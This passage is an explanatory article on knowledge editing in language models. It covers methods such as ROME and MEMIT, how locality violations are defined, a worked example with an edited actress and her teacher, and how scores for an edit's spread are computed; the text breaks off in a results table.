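# Locality violations in knowledge editing: how changing one fact in a language model alters facts about related people, bands and places

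## What a knowledge edit is and how it is made

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained language model without training the model again. A language model is a neural network that continues text piece by piece. It learned to do this from a large amount of human writing, so its continuations contain facts. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the 2019 model GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". An edit alters the model so that it continues with another city. Ideally, the edit changes only that fact and whatever follows from it. In practice, edits often change other facts unintentionally, and such a change is called a locality violation.

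People want to edit models because facts go out of date. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, give the example of a model trained in 2019 that still gives Theresa May a higher probability than Boris Johnson of being the UK's prime minister. Retraining would fix this, but retraining a large model is too expensive to do for one name. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, add that a company may want to give a model specialised knowledge about its own products. Within days of the US elections of November 2022, they also wrote the results into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). The new answer became more probable than the old one in every case, and in 94% of cases when they reworded the prompt.

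### Facts as triples

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, as in (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball → baseball). An experimenter finds out which object a model gives by prompting it with the subject and relation, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and reading how the model continues the sentence.

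The triple is a convenient notation and doesn't describe how the model stores facts. It also runs in only one direction. "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" state the same fact, but standard editing methods need a separate edit for each.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass up through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J. Each layer adds two things to a token's vector:

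hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here hˡ is the token's vector after layer l, aˡ is the contribution of attention, and mˡ is the contribution of the feed-forward part. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token that could come next.

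Editing mostly concerns the feed-forward part, which multiplies the incoming vector h by a matrix U, applies a simple non-linear function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W to produce the output m. Leaving out some rescaling, m = Wσ(Uh). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed treating this as a memory in which U holds keys, each responding to some pattern in the text, and W holds the values those keys retrieve. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students read the 25 stretches of text that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to phrases that end in a range of times.

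The editing methods described below use a coarser version of this idea, which *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents alongside the original. Here the whole vector k = σ(Uh) is one key, and W maps it to one value, v = Wk. (These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention.) At the last token of a name, the key mostly identifies the subject, and the value carries facts about that subject. All keys pass through the same W, so changing W to edit the value for one key can also change the values for others.

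### ROME: one fact, one layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the standard example of a locate-then-edit method. Such methods pick the layers thought to hold a fact and change a weight matrix there.

The first step is to locate the fact in the model, using a procedure called causal tracing. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and records all its internal vectors. A second run adds random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. A third run keeps the noise but restores chosen internal vectors to their original values, and the experimenter measures how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0%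 to 8.5%. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten consecutive middle layers at the subject's last token raised it by as much as 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs at the same token raised it by only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and they made their GPT-2 XL edits at layer 18.

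The choice of layer is less certain than those averages suggest. Benz and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris through three different wordings and got layers 16, 12 and 20.

After the layer is chosen, ROME computes a key, kₑ, for the subject. It runs the model on several short random openings, each followed by the subject's name, and averages the vectors that enter W at the name's last token.

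Next, the algorithm finds a value, vₑ, a vector that makes the model continue the prompt with the new object when substituted for the layer's output at that token. It searches for this vector by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights frozen at this stage. The search also penalises any shift in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. This safeguard does not always work. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote about the game as though it had something to do with Microsoft Office.

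What remains is to write the pair into W. ROME looks for a new matrix W′ that maps kₑ to vₑ exactly and otherwise fits the old keys and values as closely as possible, in the sense of least squares. This problem has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, where Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

The vector Λ is the difference between the wanted value vₑ and the current value Wkₑ, scaled so that W′kₑ equals vₑ exactly. C is the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 keys k sampled from Wikipedia text, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. It summarises which directions ordinary keys occupy, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The change to W is a single column times a single row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix, hence the method's name. The factor C⁻¹ makes the change smaller along directions that ordinary keys use heavily, which reduces the edit's effect on their values but does not eliminate it.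 The whole edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats the two as variants of one aim, to memorise new pairs while preserving old ones. The main difference is that ROME insists on an exact match for its new pair and MEMIT settles for a close one. For a single layer, MEMIT chooses the change Δ to the matrix W that makes this quantity as small as possible:

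Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + (λ/u) Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

In the sum over i, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and the desired value for the i-th new fact, and ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector. This sum is small when the edited matrix returns the desired values. In the sum over j, the kⱼ are u keys sampled from ordinary text, which stand in for everything the edit should leave alone. Since Δkⱼ is the amount by which the edit moves the value of kⱼ, this sum is small when the sampled keys return nearly what they returned before. The number λ sets how much that counts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, show that many locate-then-edit methods are variants of this one objective. (They write the penalty as a plain sum. Dividing by u makes it an average, which is the scale on which MEMIT sets λ.)

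The penalty involves the old keys but not the old values. That works because of an assumption: training left W as the best least-squares fit to the pairs it already stores, so any departure from W makes the fit to those pairs worse. Nobody has a list of the pairs, but the solution needs only the summary matrix C:

Δ = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K holds the new keys side by side, and R holds the gaps between the desired values and the ones W now gives.

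For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues set λ to 15,000. When they varied it, higher values preserved more of the model's other answers and its fluency, but fewer edits succeeded and fewer held when the prompt was reworded. Their combined score was highest with λ at around 10,000. Locality in these methods therefore depends partly on the chosen value of λ.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first computes the vector the subject should have at layer 8. Then it works upward from layer 3, changing each matrix to supply a roughly equal share of the difference between that vector and the current one. It recomputes the keys at each layer because every change alters the input to the layers above.

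### Fine-tuning, MEND and IKE

Three other methods turn up again and again as comparisons.

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new statement alone until the model gives it a high probability. It tends to overfit. In the ROME paper's tests on GPT-J, every edit made by plain fine-tuning succeeded, but the model then gave the new object a higher probability than the correct one in nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects. A variant that limits how far each weight can move left the answers for most of those subjects unchanged, but its edits worked on fewer than half of the reworded prompts.

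MEND, introduced by Mitchell and colleagues in 2021, trains a small auxiliary network to make edits. The network takes the gradient, which is the weight change fine-tuning would start with, and turns it into a better weight change. Training uses many example edits and penalizes the network both when the edited model misses the new answer to a reworded question and when the model's predictions shift on a randomly drawn, unrelated input. Researchers still use MEND as a baseline, for instance in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026).

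In-context knowledge editing (IKE) leaves the model's weights unchanged. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, put the new fact in the prompt before the question, together with worked examples. According to *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), some examples repeat a new fact, some reword it, and some show a similar fact that should keep its old answer. The edit lasts only while this text is in the prompt. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) attributes IKE's limits to its long prompts as edits accumulate.

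### Two datasets

Most experiments draw their edits from zsRE or CounterFact. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, built zsRE for another purpose, teaching systems to pull facts out of text, by turning relations into question templates such as "Where did x graduate from?". Editing researchers later took it over. Meng and colleagues made CounterFact, with 21,919 records, specifically to test edits. One item from each looks like this:

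| | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" |
| New object | 1958 | Glasgow (old object: Ankara) |
| Reworded prompt | "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" | "Gazi University is headquartered in" |
| Prompt whose answer should stay | "When did the wave hill walk off end" | "Agricultural Bank is headquartered in" |

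The new objects in zsRE are true, while those in CounterFact are deliberately false. The model gives a false object a low probability before the edit, so the edit has to raise that probability substantially.

The bottom row matters most for locality. In zsRE, the question whose answer should stay the same is chosen at random, and the example here pairs a Swiss tank with an unrelated protest in Australia. CounterFact uses ten neighbourhood prompts per record, which ask about other subjects that share the old object. For Gazi University, these include a Turkish bank, a television channel and the Turkish Red Crescent, all with headquarters in Ankara. Meng and colleagues chose such subjects because the model's internal vectors for them are close to those for the edited subject, so the edit is more likely to affect them too.

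Liu and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that zsRE and a version of CounterFact are still the field's widely used datasets, and that the usual models are Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-2 XL. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards.

### What an edit should achieve

Researchers usually judge an edit by three criteria, though the names vary between papers. Reliability, or efficacy, requires the model to give the new object in response to the prompt used for editing. Generality, or generalisation, requires it to do the same when the prompt is paraphrased, so that it also answers "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" with baseball. Locality, or specificity, requires the edit to leave everything else unchanged.

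An example from the ROME paper shows what locality requires. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to state that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, then asked it about another physicist, Robert Millikan. After a MEND edit, the model placed Millikan in medicine too. After a ROME edit, it wrongly described him as working in astronomy, but the edit still satisfied locality because the unedited model had given the same answer.

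## What counts as a locality violation

Locality means that an edit leaves the answers it has no bearing on unchanged. Other answers may need to change along with the edited one. If an edit moves the Space Needle to London, for example, the model should also stop placing it in the United States. The difficulty is in deciding which answers an edit has no bearing on.

### From control inputs to edit scope

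The requirement is older than the editing of facts. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, wanted to correct single mistakes in image classifiers and translation systems without disturbing anything else. They asked that an editing procedure make the correction reliably, run efficiently, and have as little influence as possible on other inputs. They named this last requirement locality. For a classifier, they wrote it as a quantity to minimise:

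average over x in X_c of [f′(x) ≠ f(x)]

f is the network before the edit and f′ is the network after it. The bracket equals 1 when their predictions differ and 0 when they agree. X_c is a control set of inputs unrelated to the edit.

In one experiment they made 1,000 separate edits to a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, each time giving one photograph a random label. They reported the average change in the network's error rate, which was 3.8 percentage points with plain gradient descent and 1.77 with the best optimiser. The error rate is a coarser measure than the formula, because an edit that makes 100 right answers wrong and corrects 100 wrong ones changes 200 predictions but leaves the error rate the same. The damage fell mostly on photographs from the edited photograph's original class.

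De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, applied the idea to facts. By their definition, the edited model's prediction for an input should differ from the original prediction only if one of the revised facts influences that input. They didn't spell out "influences", and in practice they required the model to keep its old predictions on a finite sample of other inputs. A question that the new fact answers indirectly would then count among those whose answers should stay the same, even though the definition allows its answer to change.

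De Cao and colleagues also gave reasons to preserve old predictions. People who run a model in production may have analysed and tested its predictions extensively, and other software may rely on its probabilities. These reasons apply even when the predictions are wrong.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, a method that stores edits outside the model's weights. The paper defined the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. After the edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", the scope contains rewordings of that question. It also contains "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM", although neither has "Boris Johnson" as its answer.

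Some questions lie close to the edge of an edit's scope. One edit used by Mitchell and colleagues classifies the ship USS *Lawrence* as a Gearing-class destroyer. Whether the *Lawrence* was a Paulding-class destroyer is a hard question inside the scope, because the answer, "no", has to be inferred from the new fact. Asking for the class of another ship, USS *Sumner*, is a hard question outside the scope, because the wording is nearly identical to the edit's but the answer should not change. Mitchell and colleagues found hard questions outside the scope automatically, by searching for ones similar in meaning to the edit.

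For several edits together, they took the scope to be the union of the separate scopes. This approximation is convenient but can miss effects that the edits have only in combination. Suppose one edit changes a woman's citizenship from French to Polish and another changes a man's from Spanish to Polish. The answer to "Are they citizens of the same country?" stays "no" after either edit alone but becomes "yes" after both.

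### A working definition

With a scope in hand, locality becomes a comparison between the same model's answers before and after the edit. Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on evaluating locality, define it in this way for any single question whose answer the edit should preserve. Averaging over such questions gives a working definition. For an edit e with scope S(e):

spread of e = average over questions q outside S(e) of d(f(q), f′(q))

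The function d is a distance between two answers. An edit is perfectly local if this average is zero, and a locality violation is any question outside the scope for which d exceeds a chosen tolerance. As in the case of Robert Millikan, whether the answer is true does not matter, so an edit that accidentally corrected a wrong answer outside its scope would still violate locality.

The choice of d matters. The simplest distance is the one in the formula of Sinitsin and colleagues, 1 if the model's preferred answer changes and 0 otherwise. Both they and De Cao and colleagues also used a finer one when training their editors, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole probability distributions:

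KL = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / p′(a))

The sum is over all possible answers a, where p and p′ are their probabilities before and after the edit. The two distances can rank changes in opposite orders. For a question with only two possible answers, if the probability of the first falls from 60% to 55%, the preferred answer stays the same, so the simple distance is 0, while the divergence is about 0.005. If it falls from 51% to 49%, the preferred answer changes, so the simple distance is 1, but the divergence is only about 0.0008.

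### The same words with other meanings

Papers on knowledge editing use "locality" and "specificity" inconsistently. "Specificity" is the usual synonym for locality, but it is often also the name of a particular score that measures it. *MetaKE* (2026) follows the common practice and defines specificity as the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the edited model still gives the original object a higher probability than the new one. Benz and colleagues (2026) instead use "locality" to mean confining the edit to a small subset of the model's parameters. In *MuEdit*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use "specificity" to mean the success of the edit itself.

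| | "Specificity" | "Locality" |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Other knowledge stays as it was | The same |
| *MetaKE* | The old object still beats the new one on neighbourhood prompts | The property that specificity measures |
| Benz and colleagues | Only the targeted fact changes | The edit touches few parameters |
| Liang and colleagues | The model gives the new object when prompted with the edit | Unrelated answers stay as they were |

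The mismatch can mislead readers. Liang and colleagues report a specificity of 0.88 and a locality of 0.63 for their method on zsRE questions, after editing Llama 3 8B in five different domains. Their locality score is the share of unrelated answers that were correct, but a reader used to the common meaning of specificity would think that share was 88%.

"Reliability" also has more than one meaning. Sinitsin and colleagues use it to mean that the edit succeeds, while De Cao and colleagues also require that the rest of the model's knowledge stay intact. "Ripple effect" sometimes means only the changes an edit should cause and sometimes includes unwanted changes too.

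### Entailed, independent and merely likelier

The working definition is only as clear as the scope, which is hard to draw in a family like this one. Anna, an invented woman, has a French father, Pierre. The edit (Anna, father, Pierre → Marek) makes Marek her father instead. Marek is Polish and has a son, Jan, by a woman other than Anna's mother.

| Relation to the edit | Example | What the model should do |
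|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Jan is now Anna's half-brother | Change the answer |
| Independent | Anna's profession | Keep the answer |
| Made likelier or less likely | Anna's native language is Polish | Depends on what else the model knows |

An entailed change is one that follows from the edit together with facts that the edit leaves unchanged. Jan becomes a half-brother only because, in the model, Marek is still his father and his mother is still someone else.

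Anna's profession is treated as an independent fact, though independence is a matter of degree. If Marek were a surgeon, Anna might be slightly more likely to be one too, since professions run in families. Her native language is a clearer case of a fact that the edit makes more or less likely. Children of Polish fathers speak Polish natively far more often than children of French fathers do, though not all of them do.

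Researchers have mostly worked without this middle category. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that earlier work sorted facts into "entailed" and "neutral", or into "in-scope" and "out-of-scope". Facts that are merely likely must then go into one category or the other, and some end up in the wrong one.

*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), for example, finds regularities in Wikidata, a public database of facts, asks a language model which of them hold generally, and uses those to make further edits automatically. When an edit gives someone a new father, one of its rules makes the father's spouse the new mother. This is usually right, but if Marek is married to Jan's mother, the rule would make her Anna's mother too, and Jan would become Anna's full brother. Another regularity links a person's nationality to their city of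 birth, but inferring one from the other is also only a good guess.

### The French teacher who became Polish

Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, give the example that best tests the definition. They edited a model to place the birth of the actress Jeanne Moreau in Poland, then had it write about her teacher, Denis d'Inès. The model made him Polish as well, which they describe as unnecessary and as a sign of poor locality. Their verdict rests on an argument that looks like this when written out:

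1. Before the edit, the model treated Denis d'Inès as French.
2. After the edit, it treated him as Polish.
3. A pupil's birth in Poland does not entail that her teacher is Polish.
4. Whatever an edit does not entail should stay as it was.
5. So the change to the teacher is a locality violation.

The claims about the model's behaviour before and after the edit need to be tested by experiment, though the earlier behaviour is easier to take for granted. Rosati and colleagues scored passages against true statements from Wikidata, so a poor score doesn't by itself show what the same model would have written before the edit. The claim about entailment is secure, because people born in one country often study under teachers from another.

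Anna's native language shows that the rule that whatever is not entailed must stay the same is too strong. If the model knew nothing about her except that her father was French, it should have guessed French, and after the edit it should guess Polish. The same objection applies to the teacher. Most people learn from teachers of their own country, so a pupil's birthplace is evidence about where the teacher comes from. The edited model may simply have taken account of that evidence.

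How much the evidence should matter is a question of arithmetic. Bayes' rule for updating beliefs says that the odds after new evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the factor by which the evidence favours one side. Suppose that everything the model had learned about Denis d'Inès favoured a French teacher over a Polish one by 1,000 to 1. Suppose also that a Polish-born pupil is 20 times as probable if the teacher is Polish as if he is French. (Both numbers are invented.) Then:

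1,000/1 × 1/20 = 50/1

The probability of France should fall from 99.9% to 98.0%, which is still odds of 50 to 1, so the model should still call the teacher French. The pupil's birthplace would have to favour Poland by more than 1,000 to 1 to change that answer, and no ordinary fact about a pupil is such strong evidence.

The result is different if the model knew little. If it started from even odds, the same evidence would favour Poland by 20 to 1. If its only earlier evidence was the teacher's French-looking name, and that favoured France by 10 to 1, Poland would still be ahead by 2 to 1. In either case "Polish" is a reasonable inference, not a violation.

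The rule should therefore be that an answer the edit does not entail stays the same unless the edit provides evidence strong enough to outweigh what the model had already learned. The argument about the teacher then holds only if the model had already learned a good deal about him. A fair test of locality must first establish that the unedited model had learned the protected fact.

The amendment also affects the choice of distance measure. The fall from 99.9% to 98.0% is correct, but a fine-grained measure with no tolerance would count it as damage. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.016, roughly three times that of the fall from 60% to 55% above.

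An edit can also be read as a supposition rather than as evidence, since researchers who write Moreau's Polish birth into a model know that it is false. This reading doesn't justify making her teacher Polish either. If Moreau had been born in Poland, she might well have had another teacher, perhaps a Polish one, but Denis d'Inès would still have been French. The supposition gives us reason to doubt that he taught her, but much less reason to change other facts about him.

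Hase and colleagues call the dependence on prior knowledge the problem of background beliefs and illustrate it with an old puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple should count as evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many unseen objects one believes there are. The apple settles the matter if it was the last unseen object in the world, but counts for almost nothing if billions remain. People who disagree about that number can rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple, and models with different background beliefs can likewise rationally respond differently to the same edit. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that considered a model's background beliefs when judging its behaviour after an edit.

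### Do edited models weigh evidence?

The defence of the Polish teacher assumes that an edited model responds to evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption in a small artificial world where they could compute the right response exactly.

They took facts about real entities from Wikidata and imposed dependencies on them. Where a person studied affects their probable occupation, for instance, and place of birth affects citizenship. From this world they generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, and on these they trained a transformer with 83 million parameters from scratch. They fitted a statistical model to the same sentences to play the part of an ideal reasoner. It gets the probability of an occupation by averaging over the places where the person might have studied:

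p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person)

The sum runs over schools. This model treats an edit as a new observation, weighted either as 1,000 sightings of the new fact or as just enough to bring its probability to 95%. The ideal reasoner can then calculate how much the probability of every dependent fact should change.

Hase and colleagues edited the transformer by fine-tuning a low-rank change to its feed-forward matrices, and compared it with the ideal reasoner on 5,000 test cases. One edit changed the writer Grace Stone Coates's place of education to San Salvador University. In this artificial world, that should have changed her most probable occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The transformer learned the new university but did not change the occupation. Across all edits that should have changed a dependent fact, the model gave the edited fact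 correctly every time but got the dependent fact right in only 1% of cases. Before the edits, it got those dependent facts right 97% of the time.

This makes the charitable reading of the Polish teacher harder to believe. If a model doesn't update a person's occupation after an edit to that same person's university, even when the evidence is strong enough to change the answer, it is unlikely to be inferring a teacher's nationality from her pupil's birthplace. The test doesn't rule out that reading, because Hase and colleagues used a tiny model trained on artificial sentences and only one editing method, which was neither ROME nor MEMIT. Still, edits can evidently fail to produce changes that the evidence requires, so there is little reason to assume that the changes they do produce are responses to evidence.

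### Edits that leave the rest of the world open

Even a perfect reasoner would struggle with some edits, because a triple contains too little information. Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems for model editing, several of which directly concern the scope of an edit.

An edit can be consistent with several different possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both may be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and it is unclear what probability the edited model should then give to Obama being American. Simple edits raise the same problem. If the edit is that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there is little reason to prefer any one of the many other places he or she could live. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but for many suppositions it isn't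 clear which world that is.

It can also be unclear which facts should change after an edit to a family relationship. Dong and colleagues consider an edit that makes two people siblings. The two should now have the same father, but the edit doesn't specify which father. The first person's father may have adopted the second, or the second's father may have adopted the first. Either is consistent with the edit, but they cannot both be true. The ChainEdit system records both possibilities and leaves the choice to its users.

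Edits also come without a source, evidence or surrounding conversation, so their consequences can be ambiguous. Given the edit "The Space Needle is in London", Seattle once had the tower if engineers moved it, but never had it if it was built in London. The consequences are even less clear for more extreme edits. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Hase and colleagues want editing methods to handle such drastic revisions, even though nobody knows what their correct consequences are.

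Asking people to label the consequences of an edit doesn't settle which changes count as violations. Suppose a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. That should change the probability it gives to the species being venomous, but experts may reasonably disagree about how much. If they split into two opposed camps, the average of their estimates won't represent either camp's view.

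In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had made a related criticism four months earlier, in terms of formal logic. They call the old facts that still hold during an edit the deduction anchor. The edit then changes whatever follows from the anchor and the new fact together. They argue that previous researchers never chose an anchor deliberately, and that they made one of two errors.

One error is to keep no old facts when working out what an edit implies (an empty anchor), so that nothing follows from the edit except rewordings of it. This error has been attributed to the edit scope of Mitchell and colleagues, which seems unfair, since that scope explicitly includes logical consequences. The opposite error is to keep every old fact that doesn't directly contradict the edit. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo, "Tokyo is in Japan" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France" are each compatible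 with the edit on their own. But the first implies that the tower is in Japan, and the second implies that Tokyo is in France. Keeping both makes the model's knowledge contradictory, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

Liu, Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this confusion by asking models about city A's country after a statement such as "A is located near to B", where B was a city in a different country. The models became less certain of their answers, and the drop seemed larger in models that reasoned better.

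Their remedy is to edit with a description of an event instead of a triple alone. They had GPT-3.5 discard the CounterFact edits that could not happen in the future and write a short account of how each of the others might happen. The account implicitly determines which old facts still hold. They also had GPT-3.5 write questions about each event, including at least one that the event doesn't settle, for which the correct answer is "I don't know". Llama 2 7B was generally more certain of its answers when its prompt included the event than when it included only the fact.

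Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a similar, more recent reply in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*. They studied models that state a new fact and then contradict it, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then in Paris. To test whether editing damage was responsible, they forced unedited models to begin their answers with the new fact. One of these models, Qwen 2.5 7B, contradicted the fact in 95.6% of cases. When the prompt also included a story that explained the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to rebuild the tower in Rome, the rate fell to 6.6%. Their method, CODE, trains the model to answer without the story as it would with it, and brings the rate as low as 1.8%.

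The 95.6% is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues suggest. They interpret it as proof that inserting isolated facts is flawed in principle, but an unedited model still holds the old fact and ought to correct a false statement. The fall to 6.6% is more informative because it shows that models accept a change much more readily when they have a reason for it. Neither figure measures whether facts about bystanders such as the teacher change. The paper's main scores cover self-contradiction and reasoning from the new fact, and a model could do well on both even if the edit altered facts outside its scope.

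Adding a story settles which changes count as violations, but only because the writer of the story chooses the answer. If Moreau was born in Poland while her parents were travelling through it, she would still have had the same French teacher. If she grew up and trained in Warsaw, she probably had other teachers.

Many of these difficulties come from the habit of testing with false facts. An experimenter can look up what else changed when an edit records a real event, such as a change of prime minister, but not when the edit is false. Hase and colleagues therefore suggest testing with facts that became true after a model's training data ends. Rosati and colleagues accept that an edit may rightly contradict some previously true statements, so factual drift is not always a fault.

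The underspecified cases can't serve as tests, but plenty of clear ones remain. A good protected fact is one that the unedited model reliably gets right and that stays the same however one fills in the details the edit leaves out. If the unedited model reliably identifies Denis d'Inès as French, his nationality meets both conditions. He remains French on any natural reading of the edit to Moreau's birthplace, whether as a discovery, a supposition or a story about her travelling parents.

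## How the spread of an edit is measured

Researchers measure locality by asking an edited model questions whose answers should not have changed, then scoring its replies. Older scores compare each reply with a reference answer from the dataset, while newer ones compare the edited model with the same model before the edit, which is closer to the definition of locality. The same edit can look harmless on one score and damaging on another.

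### One question, five scores

An example from Liu and colleagues can be run through all of them. The edit changes Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The protected fact is that another man, Mike, works at the Illinois institute. Suppose that only five words can begin the model's answer to "Where does Mike work?", with these invented probabilities:

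| First word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 50% | 25% |
| Northwestern | 20% | 40% |
| Chicago | 15% | 5% |
| Massachusetts | 10% | 20% |
| Stanford | 5% | 10% |

Before the edit, the model answered "Illinois Institute of Technology". After the edit, it answers "Northwestern University". This is a locality violation, and a good score should reflect it.

Exact match is the strictest score. It is the share of questions for which the edited model's answer f′(q) is identical to the reference answer y:

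exact match = average over questions q of [f′(q) = y]

Mike's question scores 0, which is correct here. But the reply "He works at the Illinois Institute of Technology" would also score 0.

Token match is more lenient, and it relies on teacher forcing. Under teacher forcing, the experimenter doesn't let the model write its own answer. The model receives the question together with the reference answer, and the experimenter reads off what it would have predicted at each position. For a reference answer of n tokens:

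token match = (1/n) Σₜ [the most probable token after q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ is yₜ]

If each word counts as one token, the correct answer, "Illinois Institute of Technology", has four. The model wrongly predicts "Northwestern" for the first. The experimenter supplies "Illinois" anyway, and the model then correctly predicts "Institute", "of" and "Technology". It scores 75%, even though it would not have produced this answer on its own.

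The old-against-new score, which Meng and colleagues introduced with CounterFact, is the share of neighbourhood prompts for which

P′(old object | q) > P′(new object | q)

P′ is the edited model's probability for the whole answer, the product of its tokens' probabilities, again under teacher forcing. If "Institute of Technology" is certain to follow either state's name, the Illinois answer has a probability of 25% and the Massachusetts answer 20%, so the edit passes. The score does not include Northwestern's probability. It also depends on wording patterns unrelated to Mike. If "Institute of Technology" followed "Massachusetts" 90% of the time but "Illinois" only 60% of the time, the products would be 18% for Massachusetts and 15% for Illinois, and the same edit would fail.

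The other two scores are computed without a reference answer. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence defined earlier, taken here over every possible next token after the question. For Mike's question it is 0.27. Zero would mean no change, but the divergence has no upper limit, so a single value is hard to interpret.

Top-k overlap is easier to read. If Sₖ is the set of the k most probable next tokens before the edit and S′ₖ the set after it, then

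top-k overlap = |Sₖ ∩ S′ₖ| / k

With k = 1 the overlap is 0, because the top-ranked answer changed. With k = 3 it is two-thirds, because "Illinois" and "Northwestern" are in both sets.

| Score | What it compares the edited model with | Mike's question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The dataset's answer | 0% |
| Token match | The dataset's answer | 75% |
| Old against new | The old and new objects of the edit | Pass |
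| KL divergence | The unedited model | 0.27 |
| Top-1 overlap | The unedited model | 0% |
| Top-3 overlap | The unedited model | 67% |

### Reference answers the model never gave

A score based on reference answers makes sense only if the model gave those answers before the edit. Liu and colleagues checked this on 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions. They let the unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct reply freely and had a second language model, GPT-5 nano, judge whether each reply agreed with the dataset. Only about 33% did, compared with 51% on CounterFact. If the unedited model already disagreed with the dataset on a question, a wrong answer after an edit doesn't show that the edit changed anything.

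They then scored the unedited model separately on the questions where it agreed with the dataset and on those where it didn't:

| | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE, exact match | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| zsRE, token match | 40.6% | 37.6% |
| CounterFact, exact match | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| CounterFact, old against new | 97.6% | 81.2% |

Exact match on zsRE is close to useless because it rejects nearly every reply that the judge accepted. Token match is too lenient. Its score is only three points higher when the model can recall the fact than when it can't, so most of the score must come from how predictable the words of an answer are once the first few are given. Comparing the old answer against the new one works better, but a model that can't recall the fact still passes four times out of five.

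### Turning the penalty up and down

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the scores respond to damage. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in a single batch, and repeated this with λ, the weight of its penalty on disturbing ordinary keys, set anywhere from 150 to 1.5 million, a ten-thousandfold range. A weaker penalty let the edits disturb ordinary keys more, as expected. These were the scores:

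| λ | Exact match | Old against new | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.3 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 |
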